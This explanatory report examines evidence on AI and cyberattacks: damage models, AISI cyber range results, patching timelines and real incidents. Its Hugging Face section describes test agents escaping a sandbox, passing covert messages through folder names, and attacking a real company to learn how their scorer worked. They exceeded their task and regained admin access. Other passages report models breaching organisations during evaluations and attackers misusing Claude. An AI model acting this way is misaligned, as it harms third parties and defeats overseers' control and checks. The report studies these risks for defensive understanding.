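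For each scenario, they estimate expected damage per year by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. To get the chance of success, they multiply the chances of completing each step of an attack, using steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' methods. If an attacker has a 40% chance of getting in, then a 50% chance of running malicious software and then a 25% chance of doing the intended damage, the overall chance is 5%.

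The figures in this worked example are invented and describe a simple ransomware scenario.

| Factor | Little or no AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 | 20% |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 26 | 30% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 7% | 40% |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $2.4 million | 20% |
| Expected damage per year | $200 million | $524 million | 162% |

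No factor rises by more than 40%, but expected damage is more than two and a half times as large. A company that tested only whether AI helped attackers break in would miss most of this increase.

The researchers estimated the figures without AI from records of attacks and case studies, and had an expert check each scenario. The figures with AI depend much more on judgement. They start from AI systems' scores on two tests: Cybench, which consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which uses flaws in real software. Experts then estimate what a given score would mean for each factor. An expert might have to estimate, for instance, how many more criminal groups would launch attacks if AI could solve a certain puzzle. That number also depends on the groups' money, their fear of arrest and what else they could be doing, which the tests don't measure.

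Nine experts made these estimates for one of the scenarios, in two rounds with a discussion in between. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of success, partly because a 50% chance of success can at most double, while the number of attempts has no obvious ceiling. To produce estimates on a larger scale, the researchers used language models to simulate experts and had one human expert check for implausible answers. The models' probability estimates were close to the human ones, but their estimated increases in quantities were often smaller and their uncertainty ranges were narrower, especially for more capable AI. The narrower ranges don't justify more confidence, because similar training texts alone can lead language models to similar answers.

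The researchers then combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a plausible value for each factor and multiplies them. Suppose each of the four figures in the "With AI" column could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. If all four were too low by that much, the true damage would be five times the estimate, or about $2.7 billion. If the errors were independent, some would cancel out, and the comparable range would be only about a factor of 2.25 either way, from roughly $230 million to $1.2 billion. But the errors are probably not independent, because an expert who overestimates AI's effect on one factor may well overestimate its effect on the others. The researchers therefore simulated each expert's estimates separately before combining the results.

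In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available at the time increased the expected damage. It rose significantly further when the researchers assumed that AI could reliably solve every task in the tests. No single factor explained the increases, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, which is sensible because so many of them come from simulated experts. The direction of the results is more credible than their size, because the estimates would have to be wrong in quite specific ways if AI actually made attackers no more effective in most of the seven scenarios.

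Expected damage is also a poor measure of catastrophe. An expected loss of $1 billion a year could mean 1,000 attacks that cost $1 million each, or a 1% chance of a single attack that costs $100 billion. Insurers can plan for the first, but the $100 billion attack would pass the Delphi study's threshold. A rise in expected damage is good evidence that AI makes cyberattacks worse. But to learn whether AI makes a catastrophe more likely, researchers would have to model the rare attacks that hit many systems at once and do damage that is slow to repair.

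## What controlled tests show about AI in attack and defence

Murray and colleagues based their estimates on AI systems' scores on separate tasks. A real attack involves a sequence of such tasks, and an intruder who fails at one may never reach the next. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, therefore builds simulated networks in which a model must carry out a long attack by itself. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that AISI used to adapt puzzles from hacking competitions, but these were too simple and unrealistic for advanced systems and rarely represented defenders' monitoring.

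### How a cyber range works

Experts build a cyber range by connecting simulated computers into a network, usually with planted flaws that let an attacker move from one machine to the next. The AI model typically starts with access to part of the network, as if it had already broken in. It receives a goal and works alone until it succeeds or reaches its limit on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The network has to be sealed off because AI agents have broken into real systems during other tests.

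A run counts as completed only if the model reaches the final step, so a model that stops at step 31 of 32 fails. A real intruder who got that far might already have stolen a great deal. A completed run shows that the model could take over this particular network under these conditions.

### Attacks on company networks

The Last Ones, an AISI cyber range, simulates a 32-step attack on a company with about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model became the first to finish the attack in April 2026, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average across all ten, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

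A newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Ten attempts each are too few to compare the models precisely. A model with a 45% success rate would have about a one-in-six chance of finishing exactly three of ten attempts, and about the same chance of finishing exactly six.

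Small gains in reliability at each step can also greatly increase the share of runs a model finishes. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model that succeeded at 96.3% of them would finish 30% of its runs, while one that succeeded at 98.4% would finish 60%.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics have questioned whether Anthropic's Mythos Preview was exceptional, because GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cyber tests. This is a fair objection to treating Mythos Preview as unique, but it doesn't make the risk of attacks less worrying, because it means two companies had reached this level in the same month. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

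AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, helped review the design. Despite its name, the range simulates a commercial research company. It has stronger protections than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately include a way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the designers predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

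AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models solved the range in every completed run.

| Range | Model | AISI's report | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
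| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

Twelve successes in a row are fairly strong evidence of reliability, because a model that succeeded only 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of such a streak. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

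How the models succeeded may matter more than how fast they did it. AISI gave them a goal and no hints. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. Blocking every well-known method of attack should stop a model that can only repeat those methods, but it may not stop one that can do research.

The test was also easier than AISI intended. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's explanation that a configuration error gave the models extra access to internal systems, although they had no login details. The builders had turned off an important Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. The result is still relevant to real companies, which also make configuration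 errors and miss updates, but it does not show that either model could have broken in from outside.

AISI says the findings should be read "as a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is a reasonable view of the models' skill, since a larger budget or a human helper might improve their results. But the findings don't establish a minimum success rate against real companies, which might have a security team watching.

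The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, thinks it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own. He also warns, in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. A ransomware gang can still make a living by breaking into only some networks.

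### Attacks on industrial control systems

Attacks on office networks mostly cause financial losses. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes another AISI range, Cooling Tower, which is more relevant to physical harm because it simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April 2026, but AISI warned against reading much into the failure because the model got stuck in the ordinary computer systems that came before the industrial equipment. The newer version later became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

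Those three runs show that an AI system can carry out a simulated industrial attack without human guidance. But they come from one model and one simulated site, so they provide little evidence about the world's power stations and waterworks.

A calculation shows how far this is from the imaginary water disaster, in which attackers stopped the supply in twenty regions. Suppose an AI system had a 30% chance of success at each of twenty waterworks, independently of the others. With one try at each, it would succeed at about six and have almost no chance of stopping all twenty. With ten tries at each, it would have a 97% chance of success at each waterworks and a 56% chance of stopping them all.

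So attackers' chances depend heavily on whether they can keep trying, and therefore on whether operators notice the failed attempts. Cooling Tower could not measure this, because it did not penalise the model for actions that would set off an alarm. The calculation also ignores shared equipment. If all twenty waterworks had the same flaw, success at one would make success at the others much more likely.

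### How long a task AI can complete

AISI has too few ranges to measure a trend, so it uses a larger collection of shorter tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a single program. It records how long each task takes a human expert, then estimates the length of task that a model can complete with an 80% success rate. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, though the model itself may be faster or slower.

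A model with an 80% success rate on each task would complete an attack of ten such tasks only 11% of the time if it had one try at each. But an attacker who can retry without being noticed may be satisfied with a much lower success rate.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of these tasks was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, mainly because newer models had improved faster than the earlier trend suggested. The choice of period may also have contributed, because the February estimate covers only the time since late 2024. That was when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

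Estimates of how fast AI's offensive cyber capabilities are growing can depend heavily on the period measured. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, puts the doubling time at 9.8 months if the trend starts in 2019 and 5.7 months if it starts in 2024.

AISI's two estimates of the doubling time soon lead to very different task lengths. Starting from 16-minute tasks, a year of progress would lead to 45-minute tasks if the doubling time is 8 months, and 94-minute tasks if it is 4.7 months. AISI found that the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out, so it does not depend on one unusual system. METR found a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering, a broader skill.

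The human times are less reliable, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take a person eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. Both models were well above the February trend, but they scored nearly 100% on the test, so it can't measure how far above.

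In May, AISI did not know whether these two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. The Zero Energy results make an isolated jump less likely but do not give a new doubling time.

### OpenAI's Critical rating

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model can reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in either of two ways. It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them, without human help. Or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at this level in September 2026 because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws.

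Outside testers largely support the Critical rating, though they differ on how well Astra does against the best-protected systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that the model consistently discovered and exploited serious flaws and could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but did not succeed in attacking fully hardened targets. AISI's later test more closely matches the part of the definition about broad goals, because the models had to devise their own attack on a protected network. Constantin reports that AISI said its results supported the Critical rating for both Astra models.

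The rating is good evidence that AI can make cyberattacks worse, but much weaker evidence about catastrophe. The framework defines severe harm by deaths, injuries and dollars, but it defines Critical by flaws, exploits and attack plans. A model that could shut down one well-protected company for a week might therefore be rated Critical, and so might a model that could black out a continent.

Astra could cause severe harm only if someone used it without effective safeguards or it acted against its operators' wishes, and the attack then did enough damage to reach the framework's threshold. To threaten civilisation, the attack would also have to prevent recovery across much of the world. OpenAI's rating is relevant to the start of this sequence but provides almost no evidence about whether an attack could prevent recovery on that scale.

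### Finding and repairing flaws

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested AI in defence with its AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that searched open-source software for flaws and repaired them without human help. In the final, in August 2025, the seven teams' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted.

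More recent models have found many more flaws in working products. Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. In April, Firefox's maker, Mozilla, released fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos Preview had found. These fixes are a measurable gain for defenders, because each removes a flaw that an attacker might have found later.

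The counts don't show how many flaws remain. OpenAI reported 81 serious Firefox flaws in November, months after Mozilla's repairs. Some may have been in new code, but the number suggests that the earlier searches missed many serious flaws. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, Firefox's defenders have probably not yet reached the stage where further searching by both sides helps them more than it helps attackers.

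Defenders can benefit from less advanced models too. When AISI used several models to look for weaknesses in its own systems, each found problems worth fixing. A small company could therefore start with a model already on sale, without waiting for access to a restricted one.

A repair doesn't protect a machine until the owner installs it. Firefox usually updates itself, but much other software does not. The *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* from the telecommunications company Verizon found that organisations took about 55 days to repair half of the flaws on an official American list of flaws already used by attackers. About 8% were still open after a year. The NCSC now advises organisations to repair flaws "within hours, not days".

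Industrial operators will find that advice hard to follow because they dislike stopping a plant for an update. Sam Thornton of the security company Bridewell adds in ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* that older operational systems may be unable to support modern protections. Faster updates would also do little about deceptive messages or the misuse of valid accounts. The NCSC found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways, including these two.

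### How much time defenders have

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour. Unlike the developer of a closed model, its developer cannot enforce safeguards or withdraw the model. Defenders who can use the best closed models therefore have a head start until an open model matches those models.

In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put this head start at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2, the best open model AISI tested, came out in June 2026. It matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks, and one from nearly seven months earlier on ranges. The spread from 4 to 7 months therefore mostly reflects the difference between the two kinds of test. The longer figure may be more relevant to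 complete attacks, but AISI considers it weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks.

Open models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full-length range run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did worse on the ranges, but an attacker could run it about seventy times for the price of one Opus run.

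OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. If the gap between leading models and open models stays the same, an open model will match it between early January and early April 2027. Haigh, using a gap of 4 to 6 months, also expects open models to have comparable cyber abilities during 2027.

The table estimates what defenders could achieve in that time. It assumes that they get the closed model on its release date and that software makers need 60 days to find and repair the flaws the model can reveal. The figures for ordinary company systems come from a smooth curve fitted to Verizon's two results. The industrial plants in the last row install updates once a year, on dates spread evenly through the year.

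| | Open models 4 months behind | Open models 7 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Total head start | 120 days | 210 days |
| Time left to install repairs | 60 days | 150 days |
| Ordinary company systems still unrepaired | 48% | 25% |
| Industrial plants still unrepaired | 84% | 59% |

Under these assumptions, most of the plants would still have the flaws when attackers got an unrestricted model that could find them. Ordinary companies could do much better by installing repairs faster. If they met the NCSC's target of installing them within hours, even the shorter head start would be enough for flaws that software makers had repaired. The plants would benefit more from disconnecting vulnerable equipment from the internet, which they could do without waiting for the annual update.

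The head start could turn out longer or shorter. AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict whether open models will reproduce the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026, and defenders will have more time if open models struggle to do so. Attackers who steal a closed model or find a way round its safeguards will not have to wait for an open one.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra about eleven weeks after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, so defenders may still be installing patches for the flaws one model found when the next model finds more.

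### Defenders, equipment and consequences

No human or AI team tried to stop the attacks in AISI's published range results. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but nobody investigated alarms or disconnected the intruder. If a security team had a 10% chance each hour of noticing and stopping an attack, an attack as long as GPT-6 Astra's median run would escape about 1% of the time. The figure would be 20% for an attack as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run and 57% for one as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run.

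The 10% figure is invented. A model also spends some of its time analysing what it has found, when defenders may have little to notice. Even so, the example shows why faster models could be much more dangerous to a defended network than you would expect from their scores on an undefended one.

Irregular's results suggest that AI models are improving more slowly at avoiding detection than at breaking in, which is somewhat encouraging for defenders. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, but it solved the Zero Energy challenge in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. If this pattern continues, companies may gain more from watching their networks closely than from adding further barriers.

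Unfamiliar equipment is another gap in the evidence. Models are trained on a great deal of text about common office software, but a waterworks may depend on a thirty-year-old controller that local engineers have modified without updating the manual. An AI system could experiment with it, as the Astra models did on Zero Energy. A failed experiment in a range only uses up time, but in a waterworks it might trip a safety device, stop a pump and bring an engineer to investigate.

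The ranges also stop when the model reaches its goal, so they do not measure how long repairs would take or how much of the service the staff could restore by hand. A water company could investigate manual operation without using AI. It could run part of its network for a day with the control computers switched off and count how many customers still had water.

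## What AI has done in real cyber incidents

AI systems have taken part in attacks on real organisations since at least 2025. In some cases people used them to spy or steal. In others, AI agents broke into networks without being asked to. By early December 2026 nobody had reliably attributed a death, or a failure of power, water or hospital services, to AI. The main harms were stolen data and the work of cleaning up after the attacks.

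### Spies and thieves

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had stopped a Chinese state-sponsored group from using its AI model, Claude, for espionage. The company first noticed the activity in mid-September, according to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work by itself, according to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The attackers breached only a few of their targets (Qasim, *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign*, 2025).

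An AI system could do 85 of the 100 tasks in an operation while people still choose the victims and decide what to steal. In this campaign, people kept decisions of that kind. Anthropic also admits in its full report that Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

Several security researchers doubted the 90% figure in an Ars Technica article that month. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group did not believe that attackers could get so much more out of these models than other users do. Others compared AI to Metasploit, a hacking toolkit that has long made attackers' work easier without transforming it. Critics also complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other companies would need to check its claims.

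Soon afterwards, a single hacker stole far more data from the Mexican government. The Israeli startup Gambit Security made the case public in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). The hacker used Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine agencies. Claude Code ran about 75% of the commands sent to the agencies' computers, according to SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies*. Mexico Business News' *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government* reports that the victims included the federal tax authority, the National Electoral Institute and three state governments.

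SC Media's *Mexico reportedly breached via Claude exploitation* puts the theft at 150 gigabytes, including nearly 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so this cannot be a count of living victims, and the tax records also cover companies and other entities. The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* counts about 400 million records in total, including vehicle, patient and electoral files. Reports also differ on how many organisations were breached. Paganini (2026), in *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*, counts ten agencies and a financial institution.

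These differences affect the size of the breach more than whether it happened. Anthropic looked into Gambit's claims and banned the accounts, according to Schneier in *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*. This case is better supported than the espionage campaign because an outside company found it and the developer then acted on the evidence. Monterrey's water utility was also among the victims, but the reports describe stolen data, not an interrupted water supply.

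The third case comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates at a university in Hunan, targeted about fifty organisations in fields including education, energy, healthcare and government. Anthropic describes three successful intrusions, in which the group took student data from an education-technology company, reached a retailer's live systems, and obtained names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency.

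In this campaign, a lead agent divided the work among many others, which scanned networks and looked for flaws even while the operators were away. People did more of the work inside the victims' networks. Anthropic does not give a percentage for AI's share of the campaign. One of the automated searches produced more than a dozen "possible" unknown flaws in a month. The Straits Times leaves out "possible", although an AI system's list of suspected flaws usually needs checking.

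If those three intrusions were the only ones, the group breached about 6% of its targets. A low success rate doesn't protect the public much if each attempt takes little effort. At the same rate, a group that attacked 5,000 organisations would break into 300. Anthropic is the only source for the details of this campaign, and its statements about the victims are hard to reconcile. It says the group limited its hands-on efforts to victims inside China, but it also reports the theft from a Southeast Asian agency.

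### Faster attacks with familiar methods

The same Anthropic report describes criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money to keep it private. In one case they copied login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. In another they took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider. They also claimed they could control the charging current of electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. Anthropic does not report that they used this ability to damage anything.

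In November 2026 Google reported what it called the first attacks in which hackers fully automated both finding flaws and exploiting them. According to Інше ТВ's *У Google заявили про першу в історії повністю автоматизовану кібератаку* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Politico report, the hackers wrote their technical notes in Russian and attacked French media, entertainment and education websites. Their agents compared software before and after each security update to find the flaw it fixed, then wrote exploits for machines that had not yet installed the update.

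This method makes slow patching more dangerous. Many organisations take weeks to install updates, so agents that can write an exploit within a day of an update's release will find most affected machines still unpatched. Google's "first" refers to a criminal attack, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face four months earlier had also found and exploited flaws without human direction.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) says it has responded to "numerous incidents" in which attackers used AI agents against government bodies and critical infrastructure. CISA's alert, issued on 30 November, gives no figure, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. CISA found that the tools let attackers reach more organisations more quickly, but that attackers still use the same techniques and exploit the same flaws. Limiting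 what outsiders can reach and installing updates promptly therefore also protect against AI-assisted attacks.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a research model it did not plan to release. Agents running these models broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes the intrusion. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, focuses on why the agents did it.

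Each agent in the test, ExploitGym, had to use a known flaw in a program to capture a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into this way, so many agents had an impossible task. The agents were supposed to work alone and without the internet, but they could all fetch packages from Artifactory, a shared software store.

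On the evening of 8 July an agent with an impossible task began leaving messages in the names of folders in Artifactory. Other agents found them and replied. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had used this message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments. Some agents ruined their chances of passing the test to gather information for the rest.

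Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. According to their written reasoning, they kept looking for another method because they expected the automated scorer to read a record of their work and reject flags obtained the wrong way. They attacked a real company partly to get around this check, but as METR understands it, OpenAI had never set one up.

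The agents expected Hugging Face to hold records of other ExploitGym runs, which might reveal how the scorer worked. METR concluded that finding this out was their main motive. Early reports gave a simpler motive, with Fortune (2026) writing in July that the agents were looking for answers to the test. METR's explanation is more worrying, because an AI system that learns how people check its work could pass checks that it ought to fail. METR inferred the motive from the models' chains of thought, the text they produce while working through a problem. That text is useful evidence, but it may not include everything that influenced a model's behaviour.

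On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed online and shared them on the message board. The next day agents uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers disclose their files, and later got the servers to run the agents' commands. About 700 agents joined the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 already established on the message board. METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined to help the others. At least one called the activity malicious and refused, according to the LessWrong edition of METR's report.

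In less than 13 hours the agents went from running commands on one server to having administrative access to several groups of servers. By the end they had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and taken passwords and some private test data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that they tampered with the company's public models and datasets, and says its published software was clean. Tampering would probably have caused a much larger incident, because developers around the world download software from Hugging Face and one altered file could have spread to many companies.

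Hugging Face noticed the intrusion with help from its own AI monitoring and cut the agents off on 13 July. Many of the agents had already stopped early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. It first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the malicious code it needed to study, so it used an open model, GLM-5.2, instead.

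OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. On 19 July an alert led its staff to investigate separate break-ins on OpenAI's network. They found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced after the attack. On 20 July OpenAI stopped the test and deleted 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. It also disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages. Five days later it ended all training and use of the research model.

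OpenAI had warning signs before the Hugging Face breach. On 8 May, an agent tried to break into Artifactory because it could not open the files it needed for a spreadsheet task. Within days, other agents were leaving notes for one another, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some of the signs and failed to act on others.

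The incident was only partly a loss of control. The agents acted against OpenAI's wishes, but they ran on its computers, and OpenAI could shut them down once it understood what was happening. OpenAI first tried to contain them by repairing Artifactory on 5 and 6 July. It resumed testing on the 7th, but by the next day the agents had a new message board and internet access. On 19 July, agents running a different model used code and keys left over from the earlier attack to regain administrator access. Shutting down the agents that started an attack may therefore not be enough if others can find what they left behind.

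### Other attacks that nobody requested

Anthropic found similar behaviour in its own tests. In July 2026 Anadolu Agency reported that three Anthropic models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. One of the models published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems. In September Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

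METR has documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Most of these cases may not have involved a real victim. AISI reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs of its own cyber tests, so at most about one run in six included such an action.

In September researchers found 18,000 posts by AI agents on the public internet, many of them on an obscure German wiki. The agents were using it to communicate, according to Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026). The posts described the agents as OpenAI's, which is evidence but not proof that they were. Machine compares this with two recent physical attacks on German power infrastructure by people using fairly primitive methods. The saboteurs were a more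 immediate danger to the electricity supply than the agents.

### Has AI caused an outage?

The reported attack that came closest to critical infrastructure took place in early July 2026. According to *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (2026), an article in the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS, attackers used a system of open-source AI agents to break into government bodies, including a nuclear safety regulator, and at least seven energy companies, and stole data and credentials. The article does not report any power cuts, but attackers can use stolen credentials later, as happened in Ukraine's 2015 blackout.

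Attacks on American water systems affected dozens of small towns. CBINEWS reported in August that there was no evidence of AI in the attacks, although some coverage has linked them to it. For example, *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) carried the headline "AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities" that same month. Most of the victims had connected industrial controllers to the internet with default or weak passwords, much like the owners of the French refrigerators.

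In November, computer systems at Microsoft, JPMorgan, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency all failed within about a week. Some people blamed AI, according to Human Events' *Google says Russian AI bots carried out first fully automatic cyberattack*. Antena 3's *Atacurile cibernetice cu inteligență artificială au început deja*, a Romanian summary of a Financial Times article, describes the network failures as self-inflicted.

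The US government said that no foreign government had caused the outages. AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One* points out that this would not rule out an AI system acting without a government, but that is not evidence that an AI system caused them. Senator Jack Reed has called for an independent investigation of the aviation failure, which stopped flights from taking off. Unless an investigation finds otherwise, there is no good reason to count these outages as AI attacks.

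AI agents have clearly caused at least one outage, though a small one. On 4 July the agents in OpenAI's test overloaded Artifactory so badly that it stopped working. The next day OpenAI took it offline.

### The incidents compared

"None reported" in the table means the published accounts describe no such harm. It does not rule out harm that nobody has discovered or disclosed.

| Incident | Human intent | What AI did by itself | Reach | Physical harm | Loss |
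|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Spying | 80–90% of the work | About 30 targets, few breached | None reported | Data; no cost given |
| Mexican government, 2025–26 | Data theft | About 75% of remote commands | Nine or ten agencies | None reported | 150 GB of data; no cost given |
| Chinese-speaking group, reported September 2026 | Spying | Scanning and searching for flaws | About 50 targets, three described breaches | None reported | Personal data; no cost given |
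| Energy companies and government bodies, July 2026 | Data theft | Agents divided the attack among themselves | At least seven energy companies | None reported | Data and credentials; no cost given |
| French websites, reported November 2026 | Attack; purpose unclear | Finding and exploiting flaws | Media, entertainment and education sites | None reported | No figure |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | None; a test went wrong | Nearly everything | One company, plus accounts elsewhere | None reported | Data and repair work; no cost given |
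| Anthropic's evaluations, reported July 2026 | None; tests went wrong | Nearly everything | Three organisations | None reported | No figure |

So far, the harm from these attacks has depended more on what the attacker was looking for than on how much of the work AI did. The agents at Hugging Face acted without human direction, but they mainly looked for information about a test and exposed less personal information than the Mexican hacker, who gave the AI instructions and took hundreds of millions of records.

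None of these cases has a published cost to compare with the Delphi study's $100 billion threshold. A large theft of personal data can lead to fraud for years, so the Mexican breach may turn out to be expensive. To reach $100 billion, its victims' losses would have to average $250 for each of the 400 million records. That is implausibly high, since many records probably belong to the same people and thieves use only a fraction of what they steal.

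### How far to trust the reports

Much of this evidence comes from companies describing their own products. A developer can look responsible by announcing that it has stopped an attack, and a story about a highly capable model is also good publicity. But a developer may also want to hide a failure. Because developers have reasons both to exaggerate and to understate, readers cannot correct for bias by assuming that everything in the reports is exaggerated.

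The choice of cases is a bigger problem. Anthropic says it chose its "most notable and novel" cases, not typical ones, so they are unsuitable for estimating how often AI-assisted attacks succeed. Developers also report only the misuse they detect. Suppose 100 groups use AI in attacks, 40 of them through commercial models, and developers catch half of those 40. Their reports could then cover at most 20 groups. The other 80 might be less skilled than those caught, or better at hiding.

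Victims often cannot tell who attacked them, or whether AI took part. Hugging Face realised it was dealing with AI agents, but it still did not know which model they used four days before OpenAI made the connection. Google's evidence about the people behind the French website attacks includes the language of their notes, which an attacker could fake. An ordinary script can also look like an AI agent, as with the French refrigerators. Some reported "AI attacks" may therefore have involved little AI, and some real ones have probably gone unrecognised.

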